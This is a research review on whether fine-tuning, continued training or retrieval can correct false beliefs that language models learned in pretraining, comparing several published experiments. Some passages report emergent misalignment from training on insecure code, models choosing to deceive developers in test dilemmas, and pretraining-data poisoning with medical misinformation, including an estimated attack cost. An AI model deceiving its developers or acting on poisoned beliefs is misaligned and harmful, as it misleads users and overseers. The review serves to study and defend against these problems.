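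Until someone runs that test, the immersive result is a modest reason to prefer explanations to bare answers when correcting entrenched errors. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained only on questions and answers, so the result isn't evidence about synthetic document finetuning.

Inspecting the training data would probably not reveal the problem. Two content filters flagged at most 2.2 per cent of any false-fact dataset, since nothing in the datasets looks harmful. A developer would therefore have to test the model after training. The problem may be easy to reduce once found. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

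A correction can leave a small amount of misbehaviour that the usual tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good assistant behaviour. Misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost vanished, but the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41 per cent, when the prompt resembled the original coding tasks. Tests of a corrected model should therefore include prompts in the style of the correction data.

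### Damage to unrelated knowledge

A correction can also make a model forget facts unrelated to the claim. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (*In Praise of Stubbornness*, 2025) taught small, older models 2,000 facts and then 1,000 more. After this second round, the smallest model still got about 93 per cent of the original facts right. When the researchers then contradicted the newer facts, recall of the unrelated original ones collapsed. Contradicting only 10 to 100 facts did less harm, but could still bring accuracy below 60 per cent.

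This is a reason for caution about corrections, which by definition contradict earlier knowledge. But Clemente and colleagues contradicted facts the models had just learned, in an artificial dataset of one-line statements. Correcting an old myth in a large model could have quite different effects.

Fine-tuning on true facts can also make a model less accurate on other facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, the training data came from Wikipedia, and half of it consisted of 8,000 facts that the model didn't know. As the model learned them, its accuracy on other facts it had known well fell by about 15 percentage points. Training only on facts it already knew caused no such decline. Clemente and colleagues saw less harm from new facts, perhaps because they added far fewer.

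A simple change to training prevented most of the loss. The researchers saved a copy of the model after a first round of training on familiar facts, then penalised the model for departing from that copy's predictions while it learned the new ones. Accuracy on other facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without the penalty. The penalty may not work as well for corrections, because a correction is meant to change some of the predictions that the penalty protects.

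*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) found that a newly learned fact can also leak into answers on unrelated subjects. The leakage is predictably greater when the fact's key words were improbable to the model before training, as they are almost by definition in corrections of entrenched errors. Two remedies, one of which rewrites the training text to introduce the surprising idea in smaller steps, reduced the leakage by 50 to 95 per cent.

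Clemente and colleagues suggest that models should keep both the old and new information, along with its context, instead of overwriting the old. People who learned that Pluto is no longer a planet still remember that it used to count as one. Corrective text could likewise explain what doctors used to recommend, when the advice changed and what evidence changed it. The researchers didn't test this, but such text would contradict less of what the model has learned, because it is true that doctors once gave the old advice.

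## Direct comparisons of early training, later training and retrieval

To test whether a later correction can replace pretraining coverage, researchers would have to give the same corrections to otherwise identical models at different points. No published experiment does all of this. Several do part of it, but they mostly teach new facts, implant falsehoods or change a model's behaviour instead of correcting myths.

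### The experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could invent 200 myths that no existing web page mentions and write 1,000 documents asserting each one. They would also write 500 corrective documents per myth, including plain statements of the truth, refutations and retraction notices. All the models would learn the myths in pretraining, but each would get the corrections in a different place:

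| Model | Where it gets the corrections |
|---|---|
| A | Nowhere |
| B | Throughout pretraining |
| C | In continued pretraining on the same documents |
| D | In fine-tuning on claims paired with refutations taken from the documents |
| E | In an index that the system can search |

Models C, D and E would all start as copies of A, so the experiment would need only two pretraining runs. Whenever one model trained on corrections, the others would train on the same amount of unrelated text.

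The researchers would test every model on all five forms of rejection, and on true claims that sound like the myths, to detect models that simply reject anything that sounds like a myth. They would then train the models further, first on unrelated material and later on new pages that repeat the myths, and test them again after each round.

Let r_A and r_B be the rejection rates of models A and B, and r_L the rate of a model that got its corrections later. The share of pretraining's benefit that the later correction recovers is

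S = (r_L − r_A) ÷ (r_B − r_A)

Suppose model A rejects 20 per cent of the myths and model B rejects 80 per cent, in both true-or-false questions and planning tasks. If model C rejects 74 per cent in the questions and 35 per cent in the tasks, S is 0.9 for the questions and 0.25 for the tasks. Continued pretraining would then be a good substitute for the questions but a poor one for the tasks, and averaging the two values of S would hide this difference.

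Comparing the methods on equal amounts of text isn't entirely fair, because retrieval may need only one good document where training needs hundreds. A second version of the experiment could give each method the same budget instead.

Nobody has done this at a realistic size, partly because pretraining takes so much compute. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, needed about 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours for each pretraining run of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Researchers could use less compute by putting many experiments into a single run, as *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) does. They could assign each myth at random to one of the routes and use one model for all of them, although learning to reject one myth might affect how the model treats the others.

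### Retrieval and fine-tuning on the same new facts

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) made the oldest of these comparisons in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*. They collected Wikipedia articles about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the training cutoffs of three models with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 wrote multiple-choice questions about passages from these articles, and the researchers checked the questions and ended up with 910. They then continued the models' pretraining on the passages or let the models retrieve them. In one version of the training, the models also saw ten paraphrases of each passage.

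| Model | No new information | Trained on passages | Trained with paraphrases | Retrieval | Trained with paraphrases, plus retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% | 82.6% |

Retrieval easily outperformed additional training, and it worked less well when the models had received that training first. The benefits may therefore not add up when a developer uses both methods to add a correction. However, the test favored retrieval because GPT-4 wrote each question from a passage that the system could find.

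Yang, Song and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026), using questions that require a model to combine several facts. They tested three models with about 7 billion parameters on over 10,000 four-choice questions about events in 2024, which came after the models' training cutoffs. The retrieval system found 20 passages, reranked them and gave the model the best four.

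| Model | No new information | Trained on articles | Retrieval | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

Guessing would give 25 per cent, so training on the articles taught the models little. Training on questions and answers appears to beat retrieval, but the comparison isn't like for like. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 the test questions, both from the same short passages, so many test questions probably asked about facts the training questions covered. The researchers also gave these models an extra component that only chooses among the four options. These models can learn what right answers tend to look like, and they can't write a sentence about the event.

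The weak results for training on articles don't show that document training fails in general. Yang and colleagues used a low-rank method that changed only a small part of each model. They also trained on little text about each event, whereas Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 varied documents per claim.

The format of the training text also matters. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, ran more than 4,000 fine-tuning experiments with Google's Gemini 1.5 models. After 40 passes through 259 Wikipedia articles about events in 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered only 11 per cent of exam questions about them correctly. Questions and answers were among the most effective training formats, and encyclopedia-style articles were among the least. But even when a model could state a fact it had learned through fine-tuning, it was generally poor at using that fact in longer reasoning,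 even after training on similar examples. This suggests that rewriting a fact-check as questions and answers would improve a model's direct answers about the claim more than it would improve plans that depend on the correction.

### Replacing an old answer

Nearly all the facts in these comparisons were new to the models. When a model first learns who won an election in 2024, it has no earlier answer to replace. Teaching it to reject a myth is different because it has already learned the myth, often from thousands of documents.

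*FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested both new knowledge and updates to existing knowledge, but only with fine-tuning. It used the commercial fine-tuning services for three OpenAI models and two Google models, generally with about 50 to 150 facts at a time. The new knowledge covered recent news and invented people, and the updates covered changed medical guidance and renamed functions in a programming library.

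After 30 passes through the training data, the OpenAI models could repeat nearly all the answers about new facts, but they did much worse on modified questions. The five models averaged 37 per cent correct on modified questions about new facts and 19 per cent on those about updates. The Google models lowered both averages because they learned almost nothing.

The gap between 37 and 19 per cent might mean that replacing knowledge is harder than adding it, but the tests also differed in difficulty. Some questions about new facts were only rewordings, while questions about updates required the model to apply them to a piece of code or a patient's case. One update lowered the minimum age for pitolisant, a drug for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, from 18 to 6 in the United States. The test question described a 7-year-old and asked whether the drug was an option. The renamed functions in the code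 questions were fictional, so that half of the test replaced truths with falsehoods.

A model that had learned an invented person's exact weight was hardly better at judging whether that person weighed more than 150 pounds. The largest improvement was from 38 to 45 per cent, and no model got better at comparing two people.

Even the medical updates are only partly like known falsehoods. The old age limit was correct until the regulator changed it, and the training examples contained the new answer but no argument against the old one.

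### Dividing one collection of text between training and retrieval

In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closer to the ideal experiment in one respect, because they control pretraining. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then put other text from the same collection in a search index and tested the models on general questions about science, common sense and other subjects.

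To compare the two uses of text, they asked how much more pretraining a model would need to do as well without the index. If D is the number of pretraining tokens, R the number of tokens in the index, and D_eff the amount of pretraining that would give the same result without retrieval, the exchange rate is

σ = (D_eff − D) ÷ R

For example, suppose a model trained on 20 billion tokens with an index of 1 billion does as well as one trained on 23 billion without an index. Then σ is 3, so each token in the index replaces three in pretraining. Singh and colleagues found that σ typically rose above 1 once a model had trained on about five tokens per parameter. Below that level, retrieval was a poor replacement, presumably because the model had not yet learned to use retrieved text well.

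An index can have a high exchange rate, replacing a lot of further pretraining, and still improve a well-trained model only slightly, because further pretraining adds little to such a model. Which models benefit most from retrieval also depends on the measure. Retrieval raised the probability of the right answer most in small models with little training, but it improved multiple-choice accuracy most in larger models with more training.

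The most useful result for corrections comes from a second kind of index, made up of text the models had already seen in pretraining. In models with 728 million parameters or more, this index gave 72 to 92 per cent of the benefit of an index of unseen text. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) also studies retrieval from a model's own pretraining data. A model can evidently train on a document without absorbing everything useful in it, so even a model with good pretraining coverage may benefit from retrieving a fact-check it has already seen.

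These results are averages over general questions, and the index held randomly chosen pieces of web text. An index of corrections would be far more selective. Pages that assert the myth would also be a problem for it, and Singh and colleagues didn't separate such pages from the rest.

### Repairing models pretrained on medical misinformation

In a study published in Nature Medicine in January 2025, Daniel Alber and colleagues put falsehoods into pretraining data and then tried to repair the models. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medication, which appeared in about 4.5 per cent of the documents in the Pile, a widely used pretraining dataset. They replaced a small part of the text on these topics with convincing misinformation written by GPT-3.5.

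The resulting models gave more harmful answers, including on medical subjects that the researchers hadn't targeted. When misinformation made up only 0.001 per cent of the training data, over 7 per cent of answers contained incorrect information. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8 per cent increase in harmful completions at this level. The increase is a better measure of the misinformation's effect, because models trained on clean data also make mistakes. Standard medical tests didn't reveal the difference.

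TechSpot reports that changing the prompt and instruction tuning both failed to repair the models, and Hackaday's *Examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025) adds that retrieval didn't help either. This is the most direct evidence that methods applied after pretraining can fail to undo what a model learned from it.

It is weaker evidence that retrieval and fine-tuning on corrections can't replace pretraining coverage. Instruction tuning isn't meant to make a model reject particular claims, so training the models on refutations of the planted misinformation would be a fairer test. Retrieval's failure is more surprising, because in Peng and colleagues' experiments a single relevant text usually overrode what a model had learned.

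The amounts of text also tell against the idea that pretraining has a special hold. For a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, Alber and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 40,000 articles, costing less than $100. A share of 0.001 per cent comes to

2 trillion × 0.00001 = 20 million tokens

Slocum and colleagues also used about 20 million tokens, in 40,000 documents, to implant a single claim after pretraining. Their models adopted most claims firmly, while the models in the Nature Medicine study became only somewhat more likely to give harmful answers. The comparison is rough because the models, claims and measures differed, but it gives no reason to think that a token has more effect during pretraining than after it.

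Checking the finished answers did work. The researchers compared medical phrases in a model's output with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, reports that this caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content. Based on the figures in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, about a fifth of the alarms were false.

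### Training against likely wrong answers

A model may give a wrong answer because the right one is rare and a popular alternative fits the question. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What is Yungay the capital of?" The right answer, Yungay Province in Peru, came 29th among a model's candidate answers, with a probability of about 5.6 × 10⁻³³.

Their method first collects the wrong answers that a model tends to give to each type of question. It then trains the model to prefer the right answer t to a wrong answer f. With q for the question, θ for the weights and θ₀ for the weights before this training, the loss is

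L = −log σ(β log [p(t | q; θ) ÷ p(t | q; θ₀)] − β log [p(f | q; θ) ÷ p(f | q; θ₀)]) + λ L_text

σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and the researchers choose the values of β and λ. The first term of the loss falls as the right answer becomes more likely relative to the wrong one. This can happen even when both answers become less likely, as long as the wrong one's probability falls faster. L_text, the ordinary next-token loss on the question with its right answer, guards against this.

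The table gives accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people, places and works.

| Model | Before | Preference part only | Next-token loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.7% | 15.7% | 13.4% | 50.2% |

Training these models to make wrong answers less likely made them worse unless they were also trained on the right ones. On a second dataset, preference training alone helped, though less than the full method. The training data came from PopQA's own questions, so these figures measure how many of the trained answers the models retained, not whether they could use them elsewhere.

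The method is promising for corrections because it treats a particular answer as wrong. Davidson and colleagues' models saw only the new answer and continued to accept the old one as well. A developer could use "Yes, the MMR vaccine causes autism" as the answer to avoid and a refutation as the answer to prefer. Liu and colleagues didn't test anything like this. Their wrong answers were a model's own bad guesses, which few people have had reason to correct publicly.

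Despite its name, PretrainRL is continued training applied to finished base models, not a change to their original pretraining. The researchers argued that knowledge becomes too rigid after post-training, but their own comparison gives this little support. On PopQA, accuracy rose by 24.6 percentage points in the base version of Qwen3-4B and by 22.5 points in the instruction-tuned version. The gap between the two versions was about the same on the second dataset.

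### The same material at different times

Tice and colleagues varied when similar documents entered training, but they wanted to change behaviour rather than factual beliefs. They generated documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice, such as whether to deceive its developers, and behaves well. Some models saw these documents throughout pretraining. Others saw them only during midtraining, a later stage with more carefully selected text, or only in a short period of continued pretraining at the end. All the models then went through the same post-training.

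The tests offered a choice between a good action and a bad one. After post-training, the model trained with the documents throughout chose the bad action 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for the model trained with them only at the end. The late documents therefore worked nearly as well with less than a tenth of the text, 500 million tokens compared with about 5.5 billion. Before post-training, the late documents had the larger effect.

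Each condition had only one training run, so a difference of 2 percentage points in either direction could be due to chance. Behaving well in an invented dilemma is also different from rejecting a false claim. Still, this is the closest existing match to models B and C of the ideal experiment, and placing the data early in training gave little or no advantage.

Tice and colleagues also compared adding documents that show good behaviour with removing bad examples. Before post-training, a model trained on unfiltered data chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time on questions related to the documents. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31 per cent, while adding the documents to unfiltered data lowered it to 9 per cent. Many of the added documents described the bad option and explained why the AI didn't take it, much as a refutation states a myth and explains why it's wrong.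 If the same pattern holds for factual claims, developers would gain more by adding corrections to pretraining data than by deleting pages that repeat myths.

It is uncertain how well such effects last. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that the effects of midtraining survived reinforcement learning in some experiments but tended to disappear in others when the model learned to reason at length.

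The evidence on when models best learn facts is mixed. *LMEnt* (2025) followed a model with 1 billion parameters through pretraining and found that it learned the highest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps. The model learned and forgot facts throughout, and how often a fact appeared didn't fully determine whether the model learned or forgot it. A model may therefore forget an early correction by the end of pretraining.

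By contrast, *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports earlier work in which questions and answers about some facts helped a model memorise other facts when they came during pretraining, but not during instruction tuning. Zhao and colleagues got good results from fine-tuning on questions and answers, but they tested the facts that those questions covered. Early training may therefore teach a model how to store facts so that it can answer questions about them.

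### Whether pretraining gives more varied exposure

The case for pretraining coverage rests on four premises: that pretraining exposes a model to a correction in more varied forms, that varied exposure integrates the correction more deeply, that later training can't match this, and that retrieval can't help when nobody raises the subject. The case is weaker if any of these is false.

For the MMR myth, pretraining clearly gives varied exposure. The roughly 100,000 documents in Dolma that reject the link between vaccines and autism probably range from medical advice to arguments between parents. Developers are unlikely to write such a varied set by hand.

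Most known falsehoods lack varied corrections on the web, and many official corrections are missing from pretraining data altogether. Pretraining is therefore the most varied source of corrections for famous falsehoods, but for an obscure one, a developer can easily produce more varied corrections than the web contains.

A few documents may also be too few for a model to learn from. In *Train Once, Answer All*, a model with 1 billion parameters needed a text to make up roughly 0.003 per cent of its training data before it reliably acquired the facts in it. Applied to Dolma's 2.3 trillion tokens, that share would be

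2.3 trillion × 0.00003 = 69 million tokens

or 138,000 documents of 500 tokens each. Even the MMR correction might fall short of this. Larger models must need a much smaller share, since they know plenty of facts that are rarer than that. But a single retraction notice is unlikely to be enough for any of them.

### Whether varied exposure gives deeper integration

There is good evidence that varied training text helps. Slocum and colleagues' models used a claim in related tasks much more when the training documents were varied, and paraphrases helped all three of Ovadia and colleagues' models.

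However, all of this evidence comes from later training. It shows that variety is valuable whenever it occurs, so it supports later training on varied documents as much as pretraining.

Varied pretraining doesn't guarantee deep integration either. When Jia and colleagues asked whether there was any evidence that vaccines contain microchips, all the models they tested answered that there was none. But when asked how vaccines contain microchips, Alpaca and Flan-T5 gave technical-sounding explanations. These models are old, but several of the much newer ones that Chen and colleagues tested also failed to challenge false premises in routine tasks.

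Varied training examples also don't necessarily make a correction last. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, whether the model retained a fact depended on how it learned later facts, and varied examples of the fact itself had no clear benefit.

### Whether later training can match pretraining

Results from Wu and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues suggest that short fine-tuning often doesn't match pretraining coverage. Weight edits can be fragile too. Wen and Zhang found that facts learned in pretraining outlasted facts inserted with ROME.

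Large-scale document training is a much stronger alternative to pretraining coverage, since it can address a claim in thousands of ways and produces beliefs that usually hold up when challenged. Tice and colleagues' result suggests that it may also need less text, because the model sees the documents last and has less time to forget them.

Replacing pretraining this way leaves two problems. An old association may keep influencing what the model learns next, as it seemed to in Jose and Stastny's experiment. A model pretrained on the correction might never have formed that association so strongly. Pretraining also supplies corrections for thousands of claims at once, a scale that any replacement would have to match.

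Fine-tuning may also depend on the pretraining coverage it's supposed to replace. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) studied how quickly a model learned pairs of medical terms and their identification codes. Fine-tuning worked best when pretraining had left a weak trace of the pair, and worst when the term was practically absent from the pretraining data. An arbitrary code is harder to learn than a reasoned correction, because nothing else the model knows helps predict it. But if the pattern holds for corrections, fine-tuning would be least effective for claims that pretraining didn't cover, which are the ones developers most need it for.

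### Whether retrieval can reach unprompted uses

A parent may ask for a vaccination plan without mentioning autism. Nothing obvious in the request would then prompt a search for a fact-check of the myth that vaccines cause autism, and a model that had learned the myth as fact could recommend delaying a dose without anyone noticing.

A developer can partly solve this by searching after the model has written a draft. If the draft wrongly warns that the MMR vaccine is risky for children with autistic siblings, the warning makes a good search query, even though the parent who asked never mentioned the risk. The knowledge graph in the Nature Medicine study worked this way, and it didn't depend on what the user asked.

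Such a check works on statements, so it would probably miss a plan that simply puts the MMR vaccine a year too late, unless the developer also compared the dates with an official schedule. That would be easy for vaccines, but most falsehoods can't be checked against a schedule.

Pretraining coverage may also make retrieval safer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) gave models misleading documents about health. The models resisted them better on questions about COVID-19 than on general health questions. The study attributes this to the large amount of pandemic misinformation, and presumably of responses to it, in the training data. However, the two sets of questions came from different collections, so the COVID-19 questions may have been easier. If the study's explanation is right, removing corrections from pretraining and relying on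 search would leave a model more vulnerable to misleading search results.

### Corrections published after the cutoff

Even if all four premises were true, they would apply only to corrections that existed when the developer collected the pretraining data. For later corrections, such as McDonald's fact-check, the experiments with new facts are more relevant, because the models' pretraining hadn't covered those facts either. In those experiments, retrieval beat training on a small number of articles by a wide margin.

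Older knowledge can help a model judge a new claim. The suggestion that separate vaccines would reduce autism was news in August 2026, but the studies that found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism were older. A model that had learned about those studies in pretraining would have had good evidence against the suggestion the day it appeared. Earlier knowledge would not have helped it with a new figure in an EU directive, which it could learn only from the corrigendum.
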